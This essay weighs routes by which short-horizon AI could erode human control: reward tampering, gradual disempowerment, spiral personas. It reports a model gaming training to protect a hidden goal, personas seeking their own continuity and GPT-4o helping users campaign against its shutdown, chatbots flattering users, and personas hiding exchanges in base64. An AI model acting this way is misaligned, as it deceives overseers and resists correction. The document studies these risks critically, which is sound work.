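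He imagined that 5% of systems had long-term goals, while the other 95% had short-term goals and tampered whenever they could. If each round of training removed 90% of the visible tamperers, the share with long-term goals would rise from 5% to 34% after one round and 84% after two. Developers adjust a single model instead of culling a population, but the pressure is similar. The result depends heavily on the starting mix. If 50% of the systems had been honest, 5% had long-term goals and 45% were tamperers, about 90% of those left after two rounds would be honest. Christiano could reply that training would also reduce the share of honest systems, because they score worse than successful cheats when the reward depends on apparent results, but how quickly this would happen is an empirical question.

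A second route, which involves no tampering, could begin with a model that happens to acquire a long-term goal during training. The model would serve any such goal best by scoring well, because training changes models that score badly, and a changed model might no longer pursue the goal. A wide range of long-term goals would therefore lead to good scores, but few short-term goals would. The model only has to infer that scoring well protects its goal, so Christiano thought the problem could arise even in systems worse than people at long-range reasoning. Edelman objected that this would have to happen almost every time, and Christiano answered that people might be unable to tell the affected models from the others.

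In 2022 he put the chance of a significant problem from tampering at 40%, which he called a wild guess. He gave a 25% chance that the second route would become serious soon enough to matter and would be resistant to simple fixes.

Edelman replied that the tampering story requires companies to ignore the danger Christiano described. He thought a company that used a misaligned AI would mostly hurt itself, as it would by hiring a dishonest employee or keeping shoddy accounts, and companies already spend a lot to avoid both. He agreed that the argument would be convincing if nearly all the harm fell on others, as it does with carbon emissions. Another commenter expected the harm to fall that way, and predicted that companies would apply whatever standard fix made the visible failures go away, much as doctors overuse antibiotics, with each apparent success making everybody more confident.

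Edelman's answer seems right for the company in the example, which loses customers if its own software deceives it. It is weaker for a company that sells conversation. If a chatbot keeps people talking by telling them what they want to hear, the company earns more and the users suffer most of the harm, at least until there are lawsuits or a scandal. Companies therefore have the least incentive to look for the problem in the cases where the system acts through people.

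Christiano's argument only partly supports the second view, however. A short-horizon system could mislead users, which would damage the evidence that people use to supervise it. But the disaster at the end of his story comes from systems that have acquired long-term aims.

Christiano's recent warnings also concern stronger systems. In November 2026, just after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant a world in which AI systems pursue goals and are in charge, and people are as unable to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he put the risk for the next year at about 10%. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover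 Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives the three-year risk as near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

These figures are for a different question from Christiano's 2022 guesses, so they don't measure how far he has changed his mind about tampering. He still seems worried about it. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises his view that better graders, and fixes for models that earn rewards without doing the task properly, will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

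### Three versions of the view

People who think that humans could supply the long horizon that a short-task system lacks may have quite different systems in mind, so evidence for one version of this view may be weak evidence for another.

The most ambitious version of this view concerns a system whose behavior is most simply explained by its wanting a particular outcome. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* (2026) argues that an AI seeking power could back several ambitious people at once and concentrate on whoever made progress. The essay cites Lenin and Bonaparte as proof that a person can take over a country, so an AI that helped one would not need miraculous powers of persuasion. The essay responds to a friend's view that societies notice new tricks and push back, and it assumes a superintelligence. A short-horizon system could not manage a group of proxies for years, so its followers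 would have to, and the plan might become largely theirs, as with the human front that Kosoy imagined.

To support this version, researchers would have to find the same aim in separate conversations with people who don't know each other. The aim would have to persist through lost notes and new versions of the model, and followers would have to keep pursuing it when it conflicted with what they had wanted before. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight researchers, who disagreed widely about the risk from AI persuasion. Some doubted that AI could coordinate persuasion over long periods.

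A system might instead have a tendency without any plan, such as flattering its users or encouraging them to depend on it. One reader of the same essay imagined several talented people becoming attached to an AI that is likeable but not necessarily clever. They organise themselves around it, working to improve it, win politicians' favour for it and discredit people who want to act against it, possibly without its ever asking them to. The reader admitted that the young engineers and security experts who would be most useful in such a group seemed unusually resistant to falling for a chatbot. That was only an impression, but it shows why the risk depends more on which users become attached than on how many.

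This version fits short-horizon systems best because it does not require a steady aim or good memory. It does need evidence that the tendency appears in many conversations, that it changes what people do as well as what they say, and that its effects add up instead of cancelling out. Even then, the developer could retrain the model, so control would be lost only if users could prevent retraining or the people in charge stopped wanting it.

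Finally, a person might use the system to gain power. Most of Kokotajlo's tools work this way. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, companies facing regulation might also use their companion chatbots to win public sympathy for a companion that is "afraid" of modification or shutdown. In these cases the person has the aim and the long horizon, and the system only makes them more persuasive. Supporting this view would require evidence that the person gains a lasting advantage over rivals who can buy the same tools. Burtell and Woodside expected money, data and expertise to decide who gained most, so the advantage might go to those who are already powerful.

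It would be a grave outcome, but the person in charge could still switch the system off, so other people would have lost control to that person and not to AI. That would change if the person could no longer stay in power without the system, or had come to believe the claims it was producing for everybody else.

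## The view that reliance alone can cost people control

A ruler who could no longer stay in power without an AI system would have lost some control to it, even if it had never changed anyone's mind. On the third view, companies, ministries and societies could end up in the same position. People would hand over work and decisions because the AI is cheaper or better, and some years later be unable to judge what it does or manage without it. This is roughly what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control.

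### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how this might happen. They think economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because none of these institutions has ever been able to run without people. Firms need workers, whose wages then make them customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, so it tends to die out if it ruins them.

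In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, the economy and the state could run with much less human help, and Kulveit and colleagues expect both would then serve people less well. They call this gradual disempowerment. In its relative form, people would stay comfortable but lose their influence. In its absolute form, they would struggle to get basics such as food.

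The best historical evidence offered for this view comes from rentier states, which fund themselves with oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. Their governments tend to be less responsive to the public. However, they still employ human police, soldiers and clerks, so they show only what happens when a state stops needing people's taxes.

An invented example shows how changes in the economy, the state and culture could reinforce each other. Suppose a country has a million clerks who process insurance claims, and the insurers replace most of them with AI. Any insurer that kept its clerks would have to charge more. The clerks lose their wages and their power to strike. The government, which used to collect income tax from the clerks, now taxes the insurers and their AI suppliers and pays the clerks a benefit. This makes the clerks more dependent on the government, which is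 itself more dependent on a few companies. When those companies ask for lighter rules on AI, ministers have a reason to agree, because the budget relies on the companies' taxes.

Meanwhile, the former clerks spend more time with AI companions and AI-written news. The companies that sell these products want the public to feel comfortable with AI, and people who are fond of their companions are less likely to vote for restrictions. Lighter rules then make it easier for the next industry to replace its staff.

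Nobody in this story wants people to lose influence, and every AI system does what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that having one institution make up for the failure of another, as the state does here by paying the clerks, only moves the problem. The clerks are now safe only as long as the state cares about them, and it has just lost one of its reasons to care. Kulveit likens this sort of remedy to a shell game in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025).

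### Getting what can be measured

Institutions might also drift because AI makes them much better at hitting their targets, as Christiano described in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether he chose well. Machine learning is a powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well people can achieve goals they can measure quickly and goals they can't.

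A police force, for example, might use AI to reduce complaints and make the public feel safer. At first it does this by preventing crime, but as the easy improvements run out, it may get further by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. People can notice this and choose a better measure, but Christiano thought the system would eventually become too complex for them to keep correcting. Investors would own more and more on paper, while their advisers misled them about what their money was achieving. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

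The essay's second half concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and become too sophisticated for people to remove. A short-horizon system could not do that, but it might well contribute to the drift in the first half. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises that half as a story about special-purpose AI, though its author doubts that the story is likely enough to worry about. The doubt is reasonable, because companies and governments have long manipulated their own statistics, and Christiano himself compares the early stages to ordinary corporate lobbying. But AI lets an institution try far more ways of improving its statistics, including ways its managers wouldn't have thought of or would have been ashamed to propose.

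### What people need in order to stay in control

Neither account defines control precisely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count.

Chin and colleagues draw on control engineering, and a thermostat illustrates most of their account. Someone must be able to set the temperature and change it. The thermostat then runs a loop of sensing the room's temperature, deciding whether to act, and intervening by turning on the heating. The heating must also be strong enough for a blizzard and quick enough to keep up with the weather. They call this capacity requisite variety, after the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's 1956 law that a system can keep control only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances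 it meets. Finally, where a system has several parts, their goals must be compatible, since a delivery company, for example, loses control of its parcels if its driver decides to steal them.

AI can interfere with any of these. A feed that selects a voter's news changes what the voter can sense, and an adviser that people obey without thinking takes over the decision. Requisite variety can fail because people lose some of their capacity to respond, or because AI creates more disturbances than they can handle. For example, if courts receive more fake evidence than they have time to examine, judges lose control even though no AI system has gained any.

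The payments company Klarna lost capacity by its own choice. It reported that an assistant built by OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, doing the work of 700 agents. The assistant resolved queries in under two minutes, while people took 11. Klarna let its workforce shrink. According to Chin and colleagues, service then got much worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to hire people again.

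Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control through AI far less capable than superintelligence, and that this already happens. That is true on their definition, but the definition is so broad that it also covers missed trains and lost elections. Klarna's mistake was expensive, but the company could reverse it, so it falls well short of the loss of control that safety researchers fear. The framework is more useful for asking who has lost control of what, and which part of the loop failed.

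### How much of this a short-horizon system could do

Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will compete with people in almost every role. A short-horizon system can't do this. It can take over jobs that consist of many separate short tasks, as answering Klarna's chats mostly did. But many other jobs also require someone to remember what the company promised a client months earlier, or to notice that two pieces of work conflict. As long as employers need people for this, those people earn wages, pay taxes and can go on strike. The state also still needs officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. With short-horizon systems, most people would probably remain economically indispensable. One reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson's August 2025 critique, remarked that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people remained economically indispensable.

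The economic part of the argument, at least in its strong form, therefore depends on long-horizon systems, but the part about judgment does not. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still make the decisions but increasingly ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Answering each question is a short task. The politician still holds office and provides continuity between the tasks, but she contributes little else if she has no view of her own about the answers. There is separate evidence on how often officials, judges and commanders check such advice.

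Much of the cultural part of the argument also applies to AI systems limited to short tasks, because writing a news article, a song or a consoling reply is a short task. People would still decide what to read and whom to talk to, which leaves them more influence than Kulveit and colleagues fear, but an AI companion limited to short tasks could take up someone's evenings.

Short-horizon systems might do their most lasting damage to the training of workers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and individuals stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which can be long before AI is able to. Short tasks often go to junior staff. A law firm could give its trainees' case summaries to a chatbot and still need experienced partners for everything else. Twenty years later it would have fewer people ready to become partners, though no single year's decision would have looked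 like a loss of control.

There is some evidence that people who use AI become worse at working without it. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials in which people solved fraction problems or answered reading questions with an AI assistant, which the researchers then took away without warning. In the fraction test, these people solved 57% of the problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. They also gave up more often, so some of the difference may reflect lost patience rather than lost skill. Chin and colleagues also cite a study in which endoscopists who used AI continuously became worse at detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. This result is more worrying because the participants were trained doctors doing their usual work.

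### Owners, rivals and experts

Davidson's main objection is that people would still own things. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. Power might become extremely concentrated, but he sees no reason why the people at the top would lose it, as long as AI does what they intend and tells them the truth. He guesses that a future in which *everyone* loses power despite well-behaved AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks it could be very good to hand decisions to AI that is more competent and better motivated than people.

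Kulveit replied in the discussion below *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that formal power can become empty. For example, Britain still collects customs in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. Another commenter objected that British kings hadn't lost their power gradually and unnoticed. Charles I was executed, and later kings gave up their powers partly because they knew what had happened to him. This good objection leaves Kulveit without a clear historical case of rulers losing power just because they relied on others.

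One of Kulveit's co-authors offered a different reason. A powerful person might knowingly accept a deal that makes them rich for a hundred years and then lets their AI do as it pleases. If enough people took such deals, others would have to do the same or lose their position. This scenario requires an AI that can run an estate for a century, so it has little bearing on short-horizon systems. But Davidson's reassurance doesn't apply to them either. He relies on superintelligent advisers to warn leaders where things are heading, and a chatbot that is reliable only on short tasks is a poor guide to the next 30 years.

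Davidson also asks why people couldn't respond to these problems as they appeared, since by assumption they appear slowly. Klarna was able to respond because customers complained and there were still people to hire. But if the AI also handles the complaints, managers may not hear about them, and if every company has stopped training human agents, there will be nobody to recruit. Davidson describes a scenario in which companies stop offering truthful AI on awkward subjects because people prefer to be flattered. He finds it coherent but doesn't expect it.

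Competition provides another check. If an insurer's AI rejects valid claims, its customers can move to a better insurer. This works for failures that customers notice quickly, but less well for a shortage of experienced staff in 20 years' time, because an insurer that keeps training juniors has higher costs until then. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to eliminate the cautious firms. Rivals may also depend on the same suppliers, so one supplier's failure could affect many of them at once. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies had 88% of the market for business access to language models in late 2025.

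People have also long relied on experts and machines without losing control of them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) gives this as the key counterargument to the claim that people will lose control as they leave more decisions to more competent systems. People already own software far better than they are at many things, and it doesn't seem to have disempowered them. The same page quotes Cotra's comparison to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell from interviews or references which applicants are honest. Someone who relies on a superhuman system might be in that position, but someone using a short-horizon system usually isn't, because an adult with the right training can check its work.

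The main question is whether people keep that training. Losing a skill is most dangerous when people need it to tell whether its replacement works. Chin and colleagues note that few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, and that this doesn't matter because they can buy matches. Anyone can see whether a match has lit, but a patient can't tell whether an AI has missed a tumour, and neither can a doctor who no longer knows how to read the scan.

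### What would make the loss irreversible

A large loss of control may still be temporary. Chin and colleagues compare a truck driver who skids, slows down and arrives safely with one who skids and dies. Control usually returns once somebody fixes the fault, but the loss becomes permanent when it destroys what people would need to recover. The Titanic, for example, could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five.

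On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to reverse a handover to AI. They would have no other options left, and the system could stop them, because by then almost all actors in the world would be AIs that didn't want the handover reversed. A short-horizon system can't organise that kind of resistance, so any resistance would come from the people who depended on it.

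The lack of alternatives is an easier test to apply. If an institution would need longer to train people to do the AI's work than it could survive with nobody doing it, it can't simply switch the system off. A hospital that hasn't trained anyone to read scans for 15 years would be in this position. But it could leave the AI running while it trained new radiologists, so its loss of control would be expensive but reversible. The loss would be irreversible only if something prevented this slower recovery too.

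The system may be too dangerous to leave running for R years. This is a serious concern with an AI that plans against its users, but much less so with one that can't plan far ahead. There may also be nobody left to teach the new staff. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says the most likely risk scenarios involve a world in which very few people understand the most important domains. Running out of teachers entirely would take decades of neglect in every country at once, since one hospital can borrow teachers from another.

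Competition is a more plausible obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind those that didn't. Each country might then be able to recover control only if the others did so at the same time. Governments have acted together before, for example when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but industry had substitutes for those chemicals.

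The people in charge might also not want to regain control. A board that asks an AI system whether the institution relies too much on AI may get a reassuring answer, particularly if the system's training rewarded answers that users liked. Boards and governments can change their minds, so unwillingness alone doesn't make a loss of control permanent. But delay makes recovery harder, because each year that staff aren't trained to do the work themselves leaves fewer people who could teach it. An institution could switch its AI off for a week to see which work its staff could no longer do.

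## Whether people can give a forgetful system memory and continuity

People can come to rely on an AI system that has no aims, but to serve one deliberately they need its aims to stay consistent. A chatbot retains nothing from a conversation after it ends, so its followers would have to preserve its aims themselves. Since early 2025, some users have tried something like this by saving descriptions of a character they met in ChatGPT, carrying the character from one conversation to the next, and publishing it so that strangers could meet it too.

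### How a persona outlives a conversation

A persona is a recognisable character, with its own voice and stated aims, that a language model plays in conversation. Suppose a user spends an evening asking a chatbot whether it is conscious, and its replies settle into a character called Orin, which speaks in riddles and dreads being forgotten. Orin disappears when the user opens a new conversation, but the user can bring it back:

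1. Before closing the old conversation, the user asks the chatbot for a description of Orin, covering its manner, its history with the user and what it cares about, and saves the text.
2. The user pastes the text into a new conversation. The model reads it and plays the part.
3. The user pastes the same text into another company's model, which plays the part a little differently.
4. The user posts the text on a forum, and a stranger tries it.
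5. The stranger's Orin develops quirks of its own, and the stranger saves and posts that version.

No model needs memory, and each step takes minutes. The user also chooses what to save and can leave out anything they dislike, so they partly shape the version of Orin that persists.

How far the text spreads depends on where it is stored. Private notes reach only the conversations their owner pastes them into. Product memory works without anybody deciding to use it, but the company can change or remove the feature. Anyone can copy public text, and developers may collect it to train later models. Training on the text can alter the model itself, and some trace of Orin might appear for users who have never heard of it. This process takes months, and the developer can filter the text out.

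### What Lopez found

The fullest description of people doing this is *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025). Adele Lopez, an AI researcher, set out to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had reportedly become psychotic, and concluded that those cases were a small part of something larger. She spent almost a month reading hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites, all by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work.

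Many of the accounts posted on behalf of a chatbot persona that claimed to be self-aware and wrote obsessively about spirals, so Lopez called these spiral personas. A typical case began in April 2025, when a user reported that ChatGPT had "awakened". In May the user introduced the persona on Reddit with a long statement the chatbot had written. Users called such a pair a "dyad", and the user's earlier interests faded from the account. A project followed in June. By July the chatbot was writing nearly everything on some accounts, and users were copying replies back and forth so two personas could converse. The timing varied a good deal, and Lopez admits she arranged the later stages partly for the sake of the story.

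Two kinds of saved text kept the personas going. A seed is a short prompt that is supposed to bring out a spiral persona in somebody else's chatbot. A spore is a fuller record of one persona, like Orin's description, that lets the persona reappear in a new conversation or on another model. Users shared guides that people without technical skills could follow to make spores. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4o, and about half of them produced a spiral persona.

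Users also founded forums and websites, published manifestos, and campaigned for AI rights, above all the right to memory and continuity. Some posted plans for replacing present civilisation, which Lopez found very silly. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, an encoding that people can't read at sight, and their users presumably went on passing messages they could no longer read, which Lopez later decoded. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, an update she wrote in March 2026, quotes a passage that at least outlines a plan for people to carry out. It sets a schedule of daily posts and assigns roles to recruits, whose first task would be to try a seed on several AI systems and report back. Lopez doesn't report that anybody kept to the schedule.

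The vast majority of the cases began with GPT-4o, a model with a task horizon of minutes. Users could move a persona to another company's model and keep it going there, and the chatbot itself often suggested the move.

GPT-4o had been available for months, but Lopez found almost nothing of this kind before January 2025, a little after that, and a surge at the start of April. Many people blamed the late-April update that became notorious for flattery, but the surge began before it. Users partly credited a 10 April update that let ChatGPT draw on past chats. That update also came slightly too late, unless OpenAI had already been testing the feature on a large number of people, which Lopez doubted. She settled on a 27 March update as the main cause. Her argument rests only on timing, which she judged by the dates of public posts, and these may lag behind the conversations that led to them. Her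 essay is also not entirely consistent, because in a footnote she attributes the frequent overlap between spiral personas and psychosis to the memory feature. If the memory feature did matter, OpenAI itself supplied much of the continuity.

### How much weight her account can bear

One person chose these accounts because they fitted a pattern she was looking for, and all of them came from people who posted in public. She had few transcripts of the conversations behind the posts, so she could rarely see whether the chatbot or the user had first brought up spirals or a project. She lists heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or neurodivergence, brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors. But she had no comparison group, so these traits may only describe people who write about such experiences on Reddit.

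Her later figures are more modest than her first impressions. The 2025 essay called projects "a very consistent development", but the CivAI article puts them at about 30% of cases, which is still a lot given the effort involved. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), relaying The Verge's reporting, gives her estimate of about 10,000 cases across five platforms at one point in 2025. Her guesses have ranged from 2,000 to tens of thousands. Ten thousand would be one in 19,000 of the 190 million people she took to be using ChatGPT every day. The count would miss people who kept their persona to themselves.

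*A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), which also draws on The Verge, says that many of the accounts got little or no engagement, and that some adherents seemed to be preaching to future training data more than to living people. An ideology that recruits through forum posts needs readers, so the users' persistence gained them very little publicly visible influence over anyone else.

Posts about spirals fell each time GPT-4o became unavailable. OpenAI first withdrew the model in August 2025, and by March 2026 about half of the accounts that Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about spirals. According to TechRepublic, posts dropped sharply again after the model's final retirement in February 2026, although Lopez said that about half of the accounts she had originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject. The loss of one model should have mattered less if saved text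 were enough to maintain a persona. The users who continued may have switched to another model, or may have kept posting just out of habit.

### The text as a parasite

Lopez thought that the persona had aims and that the language model was merely the material it ran on. She called a persona a parasite when it harmed its user and also led the user to spread it. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas accepts the comparison but argues that the parasite is whatever gets copied, and people copy text. He therefore identifies the parasite as a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and sees the persona as more like a symptom.

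A persona's good intentions are therefore weaker evidence that the text producing it is harmless. Suppose one saved text produces a persona that is content to be private, and another produces a persona that sincerely wants friendship and asks users to help other personas like it. The second text will be more common a year later, even if nobody lied or planned anything and the persona is as kind as it seems. Douglas therefore advises judging these texts by what happens to the people who save and share them.

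Biologists expect a parasite's harmfulness to depend on how it spreads. One that needs its host to stay active for months does badly if it cripples the host, whereas one that survives outside the host can afford to do more damage. Douglas carries this over route by route:

| How the text spreads | What it needs from the user | Harm that selection would tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | To keep coming back | Low, and perhaps some benefit |
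| Evangelism on forums | To stay well enough to post | Higher, especially if drama attracts attention |
| Training data for later models | To upload the text once | Highest of the routes that need people |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No pressure towards sparing people |

He predicted that distinct strains would develop for different routes and audiences. He expected habits that help the text spread, such as asking for continuity or advocating AI rights, to outlast decoration such as spirals and alchemical symbols. He also expected filtering by AI companies to favour subtler personas within months, and the cases to divide into mild ones that nobody hears about and severe ones, with fewer in between.

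Douglas said that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against his theory. Nobody seems to have checked systematically, but the reporting from August and September 2026 still describes spirals, AI rights and hidden knowledge, and mentions no separate strains. Douglas had allowed that a small population might not pass through enough generations for strains to appear. That explanation is reasonable given the decline in posting, but it also means that the theory has predicted little so far.

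Douglas also claims that personas which make people post a lot should be more harmful than those in private relationships. Brinsa's impression is that the strangeness seen in public is less serious, and that the worst damage happens to people alone with a chatbot. The two views aren't strictly incompatible, because a delusion that nobody passes on isn't a parasite in Douglas's sense and selection has never acted on it. But then Douglas's theory doesn't cover many of the worst cases.

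One reader of *Persona Parasitology* preferred a comparison with scam gurus, and attributed the personas to training. A model rewarded for engagement or approval can easily learn to produce vaguely spiritual text when a conversation heads that way and, with somewhat more difficulty, to steer susceptible users in that direction. To make someone susceptible by changing their personality over months, it would need rewards that added up across many conversations. The reader thought a version of GPT-4o that could do this reliably was still science fiction. A short-horizon system could learn the first two behaviors.

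### Sympathy and role-play

The most persuasive criticism of Lopez's essay came from a commenter who complained that she said almost nothing about what the users believed. Someone who thought that a sentient being was trapped and frightened, and that posting strange text would help it, might well post strange text. The commenter compared the essay to an account of Christianity that describes converts building large halls and reading odd passages aloud but never mentions that they believe the passages. On this reading, the users are misguided altruists, and their behavior can be explained without a parasite.

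Lopez replied that the users' motives don't settle what the personas are doing, since an infected ant might also be delighted with its condition. She agreed that most of these people acted from altruism and curiosity, but thought that many were also moved by an inflated sense of importance that the chatbot had given them. Others doubted that the chatbot was the source, because in their experience such users had often longed for recognition long before a chatbot told them they had earned it.

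Some of this may be live-action role-play. Lopez considered that explanation for the plans to replace civilisation and rejected it because the writers seemed too earnest, but people can be earnest about a game, and readers can't tell from a post how much its writer believes. According to Rolling Stone, as reported by Gizmodo, the groups' vocabulary had lost any consistent meaning and served as "atmospheric texture". The chatbots may also have been playing along. One user in the CivAI article believed the story for six months, until a newer model challenged it. When asked whether any of it was real, ChatGPT replied that it had been trying to please, though Lopez points out that this answer could also be flattery.

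Sympathy is less worrying for control than parasitism in one respect, since a sympathetic person can stop once the reason for the sympathy no longer holds, as this user did. But it is more worrying in that it requires neither mental illness nor unusual gullibility, and so little is known about machine consciousness that nobody can easily prove the sympathy misplaced. Thoughtful people could therefore end up helping a chatbot that merely tends to describe itself as suffering.

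### Acting for a model's survival

People were acting on a chatbot's behalf before ChatGPT existed. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, said in June 2022 that it had asked him for a lawyer and that he had invited one to his home to talk to it. A short request thus led to a legal consultation that the system could not have arranged on its own. The effort went no further, and Google kept LaMDA and dismissed Lemoine in July.

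The campaign for GPT-4o was much larger and succeeded for a while. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested within hours, and within days the company's chief executive acknowledged the complaints and brought GPT-4o back as an optional older model.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X that carried the campaign's hashtag between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work; some did both. Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights (28% against 15%). Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52% did. Expressions of grief and friendship didn't rise in the same way. So part of the campaign was an ordinary consumer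 protest by people who resented a company for taking away something they had paid for. The posts came from only 381 accounts, which probably included the angriest users.

Lai also found few people who talked of moving their companion to another service. Many thought that it could not exist without GPT-4o. One wrote of a persona named Rui that "without the 4o, he's not Rui". Users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down earlier, had sometimes recreated their companions elsewhere. The belief that a character belongs to one model helps to explain the protest, because people who hold it have to persuade the company to keep the model running. People who believe that a saved description is enough can take it elsewhere, so belief in spores, if anything, makes them less likely to resist a shutdown.

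An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said that many of the messages asking him to restore GPT-4o were "clearly written by 4o", according to CivAI. The messages show that GPT-4o helped users campaign for its return, but a chatbot will usually draft such a plea when asked, as it would for a closing library. Lopez is no longer sure that this apparent self-defence was just luck. Evidence that GPT-4o wanted to survive would have to come from users who asked for something else and found the model steering them towards a petition.

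Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the model's retirement for 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it daily. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. Attached users had delayed the shutdown by six months but could not prevent it, because OpenAI controlled the computers and the campaign could work only while the company thought giving way was worth it. A company that earned most of its money from such users might have decided differently.

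### What gets through to later models

Many of the manifestos that Lopez read openly addressed the next generation of models, in the hope that developers would train on them. One precedent is Sydney, a persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing search engine in early 2023 and became famous for its emotional outbursts and unusual attitude to people. Microsoft suppressed it within weeks, but by then newspapers and blogs had quoted it widely.

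In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026), 12 models wrote 4,536 animal fables, many of them veiled stories about people and AI. Each model wrote some as itself, some under Bing's original instructions, and some after being told only that it was Sydney. Newer models could take on the persona from the name alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 even produced strings of nearly identical phrases, a habit of the original Sydney that probably came from a faulty setting in Bing. The newer model didn't have that fault, so it presumably picked up the habit from text. This is only one example, and Milička and Bednářová did no full analysis of style. They leave to others the question of whether Sydney behaves with more purpose than a model's usual persona.

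Sydney also appeared only when a person asked for it, and being able to imitate a character is very different from having its aims. Douglas notes that in research on data poisoning, the amount of bad text needed to affect a model did not grow with the size of its training data, so a small movement might still influence a model. But planting a fixed response to a trigger is much simpler than planting an aim.

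Spiral personas may appear even in models that weren't trained on examples of them. TechRepublic reports that Lopez brought out similar behaviour in a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, whose training data ended in August 2024, months before the first cases. A commenter on her original essay had suggested this possibility, comparing seeds to prions, the misfolded proteins that cause others to misfold. A prion passes on very little information because the other protein could already fold that way. A seed may likewise only trigger a character that many models can already produce. If so, the resemblance between personas in different places is poor evidence that people carried anything between them.

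### A goal or a style

The best test of what survives repeated copying used AI agents in place of people. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, built chains of agents that met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the meeting. Each agent kept only its files, including one for notes and one describing its identity, much as a user keeps a spore. The researchers gave the first agent an ideology and an urge to spread it, and followed both through as many as ten meetings. If each meeting passes the message on with probability p, it spreads when an agent meets more than

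1/p

others, so a message that gets through one time in five needs more than five meetings.

The messages often kept urging agents to spread them after the original ideology was gone. One message began as advocacy of AI rights and ended as a general appeal to treat other minds as real. Another began by promoting American dominance, and after several retellings was about the software and processors that the agents ran on. Each agent put the message in its own words and blended it with its ordinary instructions to be helpful. Some messages kept their content, mostly by ordering the next agent to copy them word for word, but the researchers needed many rounds of selection to produce these. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to the messages.

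People who paste a spore copy it exactly, which avoids the retelling that ruined most of these messages, but the model may not respond to it the same way each time. One of Lopez's readers found that a condensed description brought back the same persona in GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, while OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, drifted out of character. GPT-5 also flattered users and escalated much less than GPT-4o in the simulated conversations of SpiralBench, a test described in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). The same saved text can therefore lead to quite different behaviour after an update.

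A message's style is also a bad guide to its aim. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed that their evolved messages kept mentioning consciousness, persistence and resonance, largely regardless of what the messages promoted. Lopez ran a small test in which she asked several models to interpret a message that a persona had written entirely in symbols. Most interpreted it as being about minds that should not be confined, but one read it as advice on protecting human imagination from machines, and another found no meaning in it. Nobody could coordinate a long plan through messages that models interpret so differently.

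This leaves the wish for continuity as the most likely example of a preserved goal. Personas on different models repeatedly asked for it, and users responded by making spores, demanding rights and, in GPT-4o's case, petitioning a company. By Barak and Edelman's behavioural test, the simplest explanation might be that the personas were trying to persist. Another strong explanation is that people who are fond of a character want to keep it. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* takes a middle position, in which most personas behave as if they had a goal for the length of a chat, and the goal is partly made up along the way. Any goal that lasted longer would have to come from the user.

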